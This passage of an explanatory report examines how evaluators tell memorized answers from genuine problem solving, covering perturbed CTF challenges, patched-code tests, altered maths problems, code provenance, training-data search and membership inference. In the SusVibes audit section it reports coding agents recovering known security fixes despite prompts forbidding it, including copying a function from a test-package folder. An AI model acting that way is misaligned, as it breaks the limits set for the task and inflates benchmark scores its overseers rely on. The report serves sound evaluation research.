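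Anthropic promised to release each document once disclosure was complete, within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then compute the document's hash and compare it with the one published in April. This check also requires that Anthropic can't prepare two different documents with the same hash and choose between them later. The function it used, SHA-3 with a 224-bit output, was designed to make that practically impossible.

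A match proves that the document existed when the hash was published. The publication date is only as reliable as the record of the web page, and Anthropic edited the page two days later to update the list of authors. An independent archived copy would be better evidence of that date.

The hash doesn't show that the flaw was new or that a model found it. Carlini and colleagues note that the files could be empty. Suppose a company publishes the hash of a report on the image program in April and releases the report in July. If somebody finds a forum post from 2019 that describes the same bug, the hash still matches, but the bug wasn't new. If another researcher publishes the bug in June, the hash is more useful, because it proves that the company didn't copy its report from that publication.

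A company could also publish hashes of many doubtful reports and release only the ones that turn out to be right. Anthropic listed 15 hashes and committed to releasing all the documents behind them, so readers can check whether any are missing.

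## Does the model still succeed when a known problem is disguised or changed?

New and sealed problems are scarce, and most are useful only once. Testers can instead change a known problem and reuse it, a method called counterfactual perturbation.

Some changes affect only the problem's surface. In the image program described earlier, a tester could rename read_caption to func_17, reorder the functions and add code that never runs. The missing length check is still the flaw, and the old fix still works. Other changes make the old answer wrong. The tester could add the missing check and remove a different one from the code that reads the image's color table. A model that still reports a missing check in the caption code is repeating the old bug report.

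*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model that relies on memory may fail when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, and may keep giving the old answer when a small edit does change the meaning.

### Sixteen hacking puzzles in disguise

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested surface changes on CTF challenges. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, rewrites a Python program without changing what it does, then runs the known solution to confirm it still works. They took two challenges from Cybench and 14 from Intercode, another CTF benchmark, and produced 24 versions of each, including the original. They tested 13 configurations of nine models, among them Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with five runs per version. The total was 24,960 runs, or 1,040 for each kind of change.

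The tool can insert four kinds of material:

- loops that never run, although their conditions are complicated enough to hide this
- conditional statements that never take effect, or error-handling blocks around existing code
- functions that the program never uses
- comments, which may be ordinary programming remarks or meaningless strings in several languages.

It can also insert smaller amounts of all four and rename every variable, function and class in the original code. It can then run the result through PyObfuscator, a program that renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the code, so the file no longer looks like a normal program.

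| Inserted material | Success rate | With renaming | With PyObfuscator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 28.4% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 28.8% |
| Conditional statements | 95.1% | 91.0% | 22.9% |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 24.4% |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 24.6% |
| All four, in smaller amounts | 64.0% | 55.7% | 24.7% |

Using both renaming and PyObfuscator gave similar results to PyObfuscator alone, between 23.6% and 27.4%.

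Renaming lowered the success rate by less than one point, so recognition of familiar names can explain very little of the 98%. A model that had memorized the flag could still have submitted it, though, because renaming leaves the challenge's description and flag unchanged. The obfuscated versions also keep the original descriptions and flags, yet the models solved fewer than 30% of them. This counts against memorization as the explanation, because a memorized flag would have worked on those versions too.

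A model could still have recognized a puzzle from the structure of its code and remembered the method, but most of these challenges are so easy that it wouldn't have needed to. One requires replacing a call to exec with a call to print, and another only requires running a file. Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that earlier models could solve reliably, because making an unsolvable puzzle harder would have shown nothing. The results therefore don't show how much memory helps on hard challenges, where a writeup is more useful.

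### Why the obfuscated versions were harder

Even a model that understands a challenge perfectly has to unpack the compressed file before it can read the code, so the fall from 98% to under 30% doesn't measure the share of success that came from memory. Honarvar and colleagues compared two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 on the same obfuscated challenge. In one, the model wrote a working decompression script and then solved the puzzle fairly easily. In the other, a syntax error in the script led it to try several other approaches, and it had used most of its budget by the time it got the script right.

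Each run had a limit of 200,000 tokens, and 97.9% of failures came from reaching it. Only 1.1% came from submitting three wrong flags. The mixed insertions didn't hide the code, but they nearly doubled the number of tool calls across all models, from 4,440 on the originals to 8,776, as the models searched for the few relevant lines.

Success rates under obfuscation also differed greatly between challenges, which the average doesn't show. Three of the 16 challenges only require the model to run a script, and nearly every model succeeded however scrambled the script was. Assuming the models always solved those three, they solved only about 5% to 12% of the obfuscated versions of the other 13.

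Disguising a problem can also lower a model's success rate by removing clues that gave away the answer. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of more than 80,000 small programs for testing security tools. Its file names contain labels such as CWE89_SQL_Injection, which state the type of flaw. Renaming those files would make the task harder even for a model that had never seen them. Endor Labs proposes anonymizing whole projects, which would remove both these labels and the details that could help a model recall a known flaw.

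### A cipher with a different rule

Surface changes leave the old answer correct, so a success can always come from memory. A tester can avoid this by changing the answer. The Cybench challenge Dynastic, one of the 16 in Evolve-CTF, is simple enough to show how. The player gets an encryption program and an encrypted message that contains the flag. The program shifts each letter forward by its position in the message, counting from zero. If *p*ᵢ is the letter at position *i*, as a number from 0 for A to 25 for Z, then the encrypted letter is:

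*c*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *i*) mod 26

To decrypt the message, the player subtracts *i* from each letter. Suppose the tester changes the program so that it shifts by 2*i* + 1 instead:

*c*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + 2*i* + 1) mod 26

Here is the word PATCH under both rules.

| | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 | Letter 4 | Letter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | P | A | T | C | H |
| Original shift | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
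| Encrypted with the original rule | P | B | V | F | L |
| New shift | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Encrypted with the new rule | Q | D | Y | J | Q |
| New message after the published decryption | Q | C | W | G | M |

The published decryption turns PBVFL back into PATCH, but it turns QDYJQ into QCWGM. A model that reads the new program can shift the letters of QDYJQ back by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 places to recover PATCH. If it answers QCWGM, it has applied the old rule even though the new one was in the file. Any other wrong answer is more likely an ordinary mistake. The tester therefore learns more from a failure on this changed challenge than from a failure on a disguised one.

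An agent that runs the published decryption will probably notice that QCWGM isn't a word, then go back and read the code. It would then get the right answer, and only the transcript would show it had started from memory. The tester can prevent this by encrypting random letters, so a wrong decryption looks as plausible as the right one.

### Does the model notice that the flaw is gone?

The easiest way to change the correct answer for a real vulnerability is to show the model the patched code. If the model has memorized only that the function was once vulnerable, it will raise a false alarm on the patched version.

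Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) ran this test on 68 models in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They used 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, each a vulnerable function and its fixed version. They showed each model one function at a time, three times each, and counted the majority verdict. The rates below are calculated from their published counts for four of the models.

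| Model | Flagged the vulnerable version | Flagged the patched version | Difference | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78.4% | 56.7% | 21.7 points | 25.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0% | 55.2% | 15.8 points | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 83.8% | 9.2 points | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.3% | 44.5% | 6.8 points | 10.2% |

GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the flawed functions, but it also flagged 84% of the fixed ones, for an average of 88%. A program that flagged functions at random at that rate would get about 11% of the pairs completely right (0.88 × 0.12), the same as GPT-5.2. It would also get 11% exactly backwards, while GPT-5.2 did that in only 1.9% of pairs. The 9.2-point difference between GPT-5.2's rates of right and backwards pairs is the part of its performance that depends on the patch. For 37 of the 68 models, this difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

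Nearly all the models gave both versions of a function the same verdict more often than chance would predict, so the verdicts depend largely on the code that the versions share. The models could have memorized the function's history, but the function could equally just look dangerous. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives an example from Juliet in which the fixed program exits early if a size is above the maximum, but the system still flagged the arithmetic. The system caught all 132 vulnerable samples, but its false-alarm rate for integer overflows was 90%.

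Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) also used Juliet in *SV-TrustEval-C*, generating safe and unsafe variants of programs covering 82 types of flaw. They concluded that the 11 models they tested, all now old, relied more on pattern matching than on logic. Matching general patterns is a weakness in a bug finder, but it isn't the same as recalling a particular answer.

Some of the answers counted as false alarms may be correct. A patched function can have another flaw, and some functions are unsafe only because of how other code calls them, which the models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test couldn't see. A few patches also don't fix anything. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a supposed fix for the graphics library Skia that only changed how the fuzzer's input was read, so the crash stopped but the flaw remained. The example comes from ARVO, a public collection of reproducible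 flaws that also supplied 367 of Cichoń and Dmitruk's 1,000 pairs.

Passing a patched-code test also doesn't rule out memory. The fixed function is as public as the vulnerable one, so a model that remembers both could label them correctly without analyzing either. Testers can prevent this by writing their own fix or by moving the flaw.

### Moving a flaw into different code

Shen and colleagues moved 213 known flaws into newer versions of the same programs, then renamed variables, swapped blocks of code and restructured conditions around each flaw until the original patch no longer applied. The cause of each flaw stays the same, so a model that remembers the idea behind the fix can still use it, but it can't copy the old patch word for word.

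The researchers measured how closely each model's patch resembled the developers' patch and counted very close matches as memorized. For comparison, they did the same on SEC-bench, an existing benchmark that uses the original code.

| Agent | Flagged as memorized, SEC-bench | Flagged as memorized, PatchBench |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.7% | 1.4% |
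| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.3% | 0.9% |

These figures probably overstate how much the models recalled. Two programmers who both notice a missing length check will often write almost the same line, and the measure doesn't distinguish this from copying. When the three models received only the faulty code and had no tools, just 8% to 13% of their patches were close matches. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents recall the patch more often because they see more of the program. But agents also have the crash report and can test their work, so they are more likely to find the correct fix, which is often the one the developers wrote.

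The drop to almost zero is also hard to interpret, because PatchBench isn't a disguised copy of SEC-bench. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report, which makes it harder to find the right place to patch. About 40% of the patches changed none of the places that the reference patch changed.

A drop in success rate caused by a stricter test can easily be mistaken for a sign that the model can no longer rely on memory. Codex stopped the original crash in 97.3% of the SEC-bench tasks but solved only 59.2% of PatchBench, which also requires a patch to stop related crashes and leave the program's normal behavior intact. When judged only on stopping the original crash, Codex succeeded on 97.2% of PatchBench.

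Testers can move a flaw into a different project. *CWE-bench* (2026) lists ZeroDayBench as a benchmark that inserts vulnerabilities into real projects. A model that recognizes a published flaw in a program that never had it before is transferring its knowledge of that flaw to a new setting.

### Altered mathematics problems

Mathematics problems are easier to alter than software, because a program can swap the numbers in a word problem and recalculate the answer. GSM-Symbolic did this with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems. It reported that all 25 models it tested did worse on the altered versions, and concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

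That conclusion hasn't held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the comparison on 20 open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, so harder arithmetic, rather than memory, may explain part of the reported decline.

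*GeoLaux* (2025) changed the numbers in 159 geometry problems. This had no significant effect on the models' scores, and the models almost never gave the original answers. This is good evidence that they hadn't simply memorized the answers, although a model that remembered the method could have applied it to the new numbers.

In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed which quantity the model has to find. Suppose the original problem is to find how many pencils are in 12 boxes of 8, which is 96. The reversed problem is to find how many boxes of 8 are needed to hold 96 pencils. The table gives average scores for four of the 20 open models they tested, with scores on the original problems first. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students.

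| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96.6% → 96.5% | 56.8% → 37.5% | 41.8% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.5% → 91.2% | 36.4% → 31.4% | 28.2% → 31.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.5% → 93.8% | 20.7% → 33.2% | 14.3% → 46.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 57.4% → 42.9% | 0.4% → 4.3% | 0.4% → 7.5% |

On the grade-school problems, the three newer models scored almost the same after the reversal, while Mixtral, the oldest, lost 14.5 points. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-32B scored lower after the reversal, which would fit memorization, but Gemma3-12B tripled its score on AIME 2025, so the reversed problems must be easier in some way for at least some models.

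One reason may be how Zhao and colleagues selected the problems. They had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, write each reversed problem and then solve it, and they kept the problem only if Gemini got the intended answer. This removes many faulty problems, but also those that were too hard for Gemini. The missing number also appears in the original problem, so a model that had memorized that problem could recall the number.

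The clearest signs of recall are wrong answers that would have been right for the original problem, and Zhao and colleagues found some of these. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) similarly reports that some models still gave the expected answer to word problems, with exactly the same reasoning as before, after the question had been removed. But the missing question is sometimes obvious, since a story about buying apples and pears usually ends by asking for the total.

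### When memory makes an easy problem hard

Recalling a known problem can also lower a model's score. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed well-known puzzles so that the answer became trivial. A river-crossing puzzle, for instance, becomes trivial if the boat has room for everyone. Models often failed these easy versions, and some of their answers included reasoning from the original puzzle.

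The researchers then retold the same easy problems as different stories. On 64 problems with easily checked answers, all nine models did better with the unfamiliar story than with the familiar one. The familiar wording apparently led the models to the wrong solution. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation because the two versions differ in wording but require the same reasoning, which also makes this comparison more convincing than an ordinary before-and-after test.

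*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of error in 11 leading models of the time. They were nearly perfect on 25 famous logic puzzles but did clearly worse than people on 149 altered versions, often repeating a solution that no longer worked. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and showed models examples of the new rules. Qwen2.5 32B still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain, and less capable models did so even more often.

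These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The results still show that remembering a solution can make a model perform worse. A tester who looks only for successes that memory made possible will miss this effect.

### When the change breaks the problem

A careless change can leave a problem with no solution, or with several. If a tester changed the cipher to multiply each letter's number by 2 instead of shifting it, A and N would both encrypt to A, since 0 × 2 and 13 × 2 both equal 0 modulo 26. No model could then recover the flag with certainty, and its failure would look like poor reasoning.

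Running a known solution, as Evolve-CTF does, catches many such errors in code. Honarvar and colleagues had to drop several Intercode challenges because they lacked a working solution or contained deliberate syntax errors that the tool couldn't process. Shen and colleagues repaired broken changes by hand and checked that each moved flaw still caused the same crash. Word problems have no such automatic check. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini reject any problem that had more than one answer or gave the answer away, but a model can also make mistakes when checking problems.

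### Comparing the drop with newer problems

To tell added difficulty from lost memory, a tester can make the same change to problems that are newer than the model. The model can't have memorized those answers, so any drop there comes from the change itself. This combines perturbation with a time split:

extra drop = (old, original − old, changed) − (new, original − new, changed)

In this invented example, a tester inserts unused code into both old and new challenges. The last two rows show two possible results for the new challenges.

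| Invented results | Original | Changed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old challenges | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| New challenges, possibility A | 60% | 37% | 23 points |
| New challenges, possibility B | 60% | 53% | 7 points |

In possibility A, the extra code lowers the model's score almost as much on challenges it can't have seen as on the old ones. Difficulty explains nearly all of the drop, and the 2-point difference could be chance. In possibility B, the score falls 18 points more on the old challenges than on the new ones, which suggests that the model had been using something it remembered and that the inserted code prevented this.

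The change has to be moderate, because if the model fails every changed problem, both changed scores are zero and the formula reduces to an ordinary time split. PyObfuscator would therefore be a poor choice, while Evolve-CTF's mixed insertions, which left the success rate at 64%, would be much better. Evolve-CTF itself has no time split, because all its challenges come from benchmarks that were public before the models came out.

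The same control works when the answer has been changed, but the tester counts how often the model gives the old answer. Subtracting the position is a natural way to undo a cipher like Dynastic, so a model that has never seen the challenge might try it after reading the code carelessly. Suppose a model uses the old rule on 12 of 50 altered versions of published ciphers. If it makes the corresponding mistake on 10 of 50 altered versions of unpublished ciphers, careless reading is the likely cause, but if it does so on only one of 50, memory is much more likely.

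*AutoTrace* (2026) points out that patched pairs reduce the advantage of memory but don't remove it, and that a definitive test needs flaws disclosed after every model's cutoff. None of the 744 CVEs in its test were that recent.

In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) tested models on vulnerable and patched code for 417 Linux kernel flaws. Of these, 314 were from before 2025 and 103 were from 2025, which they treated as later than the models' training. They measured each model's bias as its accuracy on vulnerable code minus its accuracy on patched code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would score +100 points. The scores ranged from −85.5 to +94.8, and each model's bias was much the same on old and new flaws.

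This suggests that the false alarms come from a general tendency to flag code, not from memory of particular CVEs. It is weaker evidence that the models had memorized nothing useful. The best model reached only 52.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the models had hardly any success on the old flaws that memory could explain. The same test on models that perform well would be more informative.

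### Problems without a known answer

Counterfactual perturbation works best when the tester knows the right answer both before and after the change. For an open research problem, nobody knows either answer. Removing one condition from an unsolved conjecture could make it trivial, false or just as hard as before, and the tester may be unable to tell which.

A tester can disguise an open problem, for example by restating a question about networks in terms of matrices. If the model produces a proof, a proof checker can check it in either form. But if the model solves only the familiar version, the restatement may have made the problem harder, and one problem is too few to measure how much disguising problems typically lowers the model's success rate.

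After a model proves a statement, a tester can make the statement false by removing a condition the proof depends on, then ask the model to prove it again. If the model repeats the old proof, it hasn't checked whether each step still holds. That is a reason to doubt its reasoning on the altered problem, but it doesn't show where the original proof came from.

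## Can a solution be traced back to its source?

A model that reproduces a published answer may also reproduce details irrelevant to solving the problem, such as a programmer's typo. Anyone who has the answer can look for such details. Searching the training data, or retraining the model without a suspected source, gives stronger evidence, but usually only the developer can do either.

### Comments, typos and CVE numbers

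Endor Labs, which sells software security products, ranks coding agents on a benchmark called SusVibes. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) explains that each task is based on a feature that a programmer wrote insecurely and somebody later fixed. The agent has to write the feature from a description that doesn't mention the flaw. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and a hidden set checks whether it is secure.

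In June 2026, Compagna published Endor Labs' audit of 17 model-harness combinations. It confirmed 182 cases in which an agent had recovered the known fix, even though the prompt forbade doing so. The auditors classed 137 of these as recall from training and 6 as copies found in the workspace, leaving 39 from the version history or the web.

To decide whether the model had recalled a solution, the auditors looked for long comments copied word for word, odd phrasing, typos, exact names of settings, and CVE numbers that were in the patch but not in the prompt. A similar line of code wasn't enough. In a task from Plone, a system for managing websites, the model wrote the comment "You can control which mimetypes may be shown inline" and continued it exactly as the original programmer had, though the task description contained nothing like it.

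The same marks can appear when a model looks up a solution instead of recalling it. In a task from Mako, a Python template library, Claude Opus 4.8 found a working copy of the missing function in .tox, a folder of packages installed for testing. It copied the function character for character, including a comment that cites bug report 366. An auditor who saw only the patch could easily have mistaken this for recall, so auditors need the transcript to tell the two apart.

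Compagna published the scores of the four newest combinations before and after the re-evaluation:

| Harness and model | Works, before → after | Works and is secure, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% → 73.7% | 23.5% → 14.5% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.9% → 75.4% | 24.7% → 20.7% |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 78.3% → 75.4% | 16.3% → 14.0% |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.5% → 79.3% | 16.9% → 17.9% |

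Endor Labs also corrected errors in its security scoring, so removing copied fixes doesn't account for all of the change. The corrections are probably why Gemini's security score rose. The percentages fit a total of 166 tasks before and 179 after, so the two sets of scores may not cover the same tasks.

Endor Labs has a commercial interest in showing that AI agents write insecure code, and its classification depends on a language model's judgment of patches that software has flagged as suspicious. Some verdicts are still hard to dispute. In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Compagna describes a patch for the numerical library numpy that matches 34 lines of the real fix exactly, including a comment that the old behavior "really should raise an error". For python-rsa, an encryption library, the model being tested cited CVE-2020-13757, which appears in neither the task nor the code.

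Other cases are harder to judge. For jwcrypto, another encryption library, Claude Fable 5 limited the size of compressed messages, as the real fix did. The auditors leaned toward independent work because the model formatted its error message differently and had reasoned about compression ratios, but they couldn't rule out recall. The number of confirmed cases for Fable 5 also rose from 38 in June to 40 in September. Running the same audit on fixes newer than the model could help estimate the error rate, since any verdict of recall would be a false alarm.

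Some tasks can expose recall because their hidden tests are almost impossible to pass honestly. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026), also by Compagna, gives the example of a test that expects a complicated error message from the real fix. When a model passes such a task, the auditors look more closely. Five of Fable 5's 33 recall cases in Claude Code were on these tasks. The auditors found 28 recall cases when the same model ran in Cursor, so the harness changed the count somewhat, but recall remained the main problem.

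Which model ranks first can depend on these verdicts. In Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026), Claude Opus 5 has a security score of 46.4% if memorized solutions count and 32.4% if they don't. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 41.3% and 37.4%. The lower figures treat every memorized solution as a failure, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without memory. If the auditors caught every memorized solution, each model's success rate without memory lies between its two scores. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the audit which model is better at working out a secure solution.

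### Would anyone have written the same line?

In the image program described earlier, the natural fix is a line such as `if (len > MAX_CAPTION) return -1;`. The file already contains the variable, the constant and the usual error code, so independent fixes are likely to match. *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (2024) rejects similarity as a test of memorization because many short functions have only a few natural forms, and a model can arrive at one of them without having seen it.

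How much a match proves depends on how often it would happen without recall:

odds of recall after the match = odds before × (chance of the match with recall ÷ chance of the match without it)

Suppose a model that has memorized the fix writes this exact line 90% of the time, and one that hasn't writes it 60% of the time. If the tester initially put the probability of recall at 50%, the match raises it only to 60%. A copied 12-word comment is much stronger evidence. If a model would write that comment by chance once in a million attempts and from memory 10% of the time, the match multiplies the odds of recall by 100,000.

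The patch similarity measure that Shen and colleagues used on SEC-bench does poorly at telling copying from coincidence. It gives 60% of the weight to the changed code and 40% to the surrounding control flow and data flow, and counts patches that score above 0.75 as memorized. In their example, a fix for the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same check in the same place as the developers but worded the error message differently. The measure matches the two patches because it removes comments and hides the contents of text strings. This helps it find reworded copies but discards the details that best separate copying from coincidence.

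Shen and colleagues checked some patches by hand and found no false positives at that threshold. Checking by hand can confirm that two patches are alike, but not that a model remembered one of them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't identify what the models trained on.

Other researchers reduce chance matches by ignoring short ones. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) requires at least 20 matching tokens, or about five lines. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) requires six lines. The one-line check in the image program would fall below both thresholds, as would many real security fixes.

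A model that never trained on the code can show how often matches occur by chance. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B the beginnings of Python functions from a collection in its training data. The model completed 1.6% of them almost word for word. A version saved before the model trained on that collection did so for 1.2%. Most of the matches therefore don't show that the model memorized the collection, though the earlier version may have trained on similar code elsewhere.

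Low similarity doesn't rule out recall either. In *FormulaCode* (2026), agents had to make programs run faster, and their patches shared at most about 6% of their characters with the experts' patches. The agents clearly weren't copying word for word, but they could still have remembered which calculation to speed up and written the change in their own way.

### Following the code's ancestry

Testers can more easily establish whether an answer was public than whether the model used it. For a software flaw, they can search other programs for copies of the vulnerable function, a method called *clone detection*, and then check whether anyone fixed one of the copies.

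Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, use the standard division of clones into four types:

- identical code, apart from spacing and comments
- code with different names or fixed values
- code with some statements added, removed or changed
- different code that does the same thing.

A common way to find the first type is *Winnowing*, the algorithm behind the plagiarism detector MOSS. It strips out spacing and comments, computes a number, called a hash, for every run of five characters, and keeps the lowest of every four consecutive hashes. Suppose part of a function gives the hashes 61, 23, 80, 45, 17, 52, 90 and 34. The lowest of the first four is 23, and the lowest of every later group of four is 17, so the program stores only 23 and 17 as *fingerprints*. Four consecutive hashes cover eight characters,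 so any two files that share eight characters in a row will have at least one fingerprint in common.

Renaming variables changes many of the hashes, and comparing a fragment with billions of files takes too long. Gurioli and colleagues therefore trained a small model to pick the 100 most similar files, which Winnowing then ranks. In a collection of 100,000 pieces of code with some names changed, this matched Winnowing alone on fragments of 30 tokens and did up to 5.4% better on fragments of 60 or more. They left out the last two types of clone because heavily altered code may not have a single source.

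Once the tester has found a copy of the code, its version history shows when the code was changed. For example, if the image program took its caption function from an older library whose maintainers added a length check in 2014, the fix was public long before the model was trained. Where the code came from also matters a great deal for the attack on FreeBSD's file server mentioned earlier.

Tracing the code to an older copy shows that a source existed, but the model may still have found the flaw by reading the function. A search that finds no older copy is only moderate evidence of a discovery, because the same mistake may be in a program that somebody rewrote from the original, or someone may have described it in a mailing list post that contains no code.

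### Searching the training data

If the training data is public, a tester can search it for pieces of the model's answer. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this search. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It takes 4.5 seconds on average to process an answer of about 460 tokens.

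The search is fast because of an index called a *suffix array*. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end, and the index lists every suffix in alphabetical order. If the training data were just the sentence "check the length before you copy the caption", and the index worked with whole words, it would look like this:

| Order | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 1 | before you copy the caption |
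| 2 | caption |
| 3 | check the length before you copy the caption |
| 4 | copy the caption |
| 5 | length before you copy the caption |
| 6 | the caption |
| 7 | the length before you copy the caption |
| 8 | you copy the caption |

Suppose the model writes "check the length before copying". The tool finds that this phrase would go between entries 2 and 3 in the list. The longest match must be with one of these two neighbors. Entry 3 shares the first four words, so "check the length before" is the longest match that starts at "check". The tool then repeats the search from each later word. Starting at "the" gives "the length before", but the tool drops this match because the longer one contains it.

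This would still leave many dull matches, so the tool keeps only the ones least likely to occur by chance. For each match, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in the training data, then keeps the matches with the lowest products. The number of matches it keeps is at most 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. Long phrases and rare words therefore rank highest. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and sorts them by relevance to the whole conversation.

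*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a short biography of Celine Dion. Its matches in the training data include "Her career took off when she won the 1988", which could come from any of many articles about the singer. Liu and colleagues show a similar case in mathematics. OLMo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME competition, and one line of its solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, is also in the training data. Any student might write that line, so the match doesn't show that the model had seen this problem before.

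Liu and colleagues warn that a document that matches an answer didn't necessarily cause it. The tool also finds only exact matches, so it misses paraphrases. Gurioli and colleagues point out that it therefore works poorly on code, since renaming a variable breaks a match.

Outsiders can't search the training data of the leading commercial models. California has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). OpenAI's summary names only broad groups, such as public material and data from partners. xAI, which is challenging the law in court, argues that even a partial account of its sources could help competitors.

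### Did the model train on this document?

When the training data is secret, a tester can try *membership inference*, which looks for signs in the model's predictions that a particular text was in its training data. Many of these methods use the probability that the model gives to each token of the text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) describes a well-known one, Min-K%, which considers only the least likely tokens. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from its training data should contain fewer. For a text *x*, the score is:

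Min-K%(*x*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ (over tokens *i* in *S*) log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

*S* is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and |*S*| is the number of tokens in it. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. In this invented example, each text has ten tokens and K is 20, so the score depends only on the two least likely tokens.

| Invented text | Two lowest probabilities | Score |
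|---|---|---|
| Comment from a published fix | 0.20 and 0.10 | −1.96 |
| Comment the tester has just written | 0.02 and 0.005 | −4.61 |
| Length check the tester has just written | 0.40 and 0.25 | −1.15 |

With a threshold of −3, the test classifies both comments correctly but wrongly flags the length check, because ordinary code is easy to predict. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) identifies this weakness for any new text made of common words. A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's score to account for the other tokens that were likely at that point. This requires the probability of every possible next token, which closed models don't provide.

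The early results looked better than they were because of how researchers chose the texts. A typical test set used Wikipedia articles from before 2023 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as new ones. The two groups differ in topics, names and dates, so a method can separate them without consulting the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) makes this argument and uses such "blind" methods for comparison. On a fair test set, blind methods should do no better than guessing.

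In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the words in six published test sets and found large differences between the two groups of texts in all six. They concluded that these differences undermine earlier claims of strong memorization. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) likewise found that Min-K% was distinguishing texts by period rather than identifying training documents.

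Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the methods without this help on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on a public collection called the Pile. In most settings, the methods barely beat guessing. They give two reasons. The models see each text only a few times among a huge number of others, and many texts outside the training data overlap with texts in it, which makes the two groups hard to tell apart.

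Researchers continue to propose new scores. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses shared word sequences, and *Gap-K%* (2026) uses the gap between the model's top prediction and the real token. The retraining experiment by Banaei and colleagues is a better guide to what is possible, because the documents the model saw were chosen at random. Even their improved test detected fewer than a third of the documents inserted once. Membership inference is therefore of little use for a single obscure writeup.

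### Estimating a document's influence

A developer can ask a more useful question: would the answer have been different without this document? *Influence functions* estimate this without retraining the model. Let *L*(*a*) be the model's loss on an answer *a*, which is lower the more probable the model considers the answer. If the training data has *n* documents, removing document *z* changes the loss by approximately:

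change in *L*(*a*) ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Each ∇ is a *gradient*, a list of how much the loss would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. If the gradients for the answer and the document point in similar directions, training on the document also made the answer more likely. *H* describes how the gradients of the training loss change as the parameters change, and its inverse corrects for this. A large positive result means the answer would become less likely without the document.

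For a model with a billion parameters, *H* has a billion rows and columns. Storing it at two bytes per entry would take two million terabytes, so researchers have to approximate it. A full search also needs a gradient for every training document, which takes about as much computation as a pass through the training data. Liu and colleagues considered the method impractical for trillions of tokens and chose text matching for OLMoTrace instead.

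*TRAK* (2023) describes a test of attribution methods on mT5, a multilingual language model. The researchers train the model further on a set of abstracts and note which facts it gets right only afterward. The method must then identify the abstracts that contain each fact. A similar security test could train a model on writeups and look at the flaws it finds only afterward. But the model didn't necessarily learn a fact from an abstract that states it, so a method could find the real source and still score poorly.

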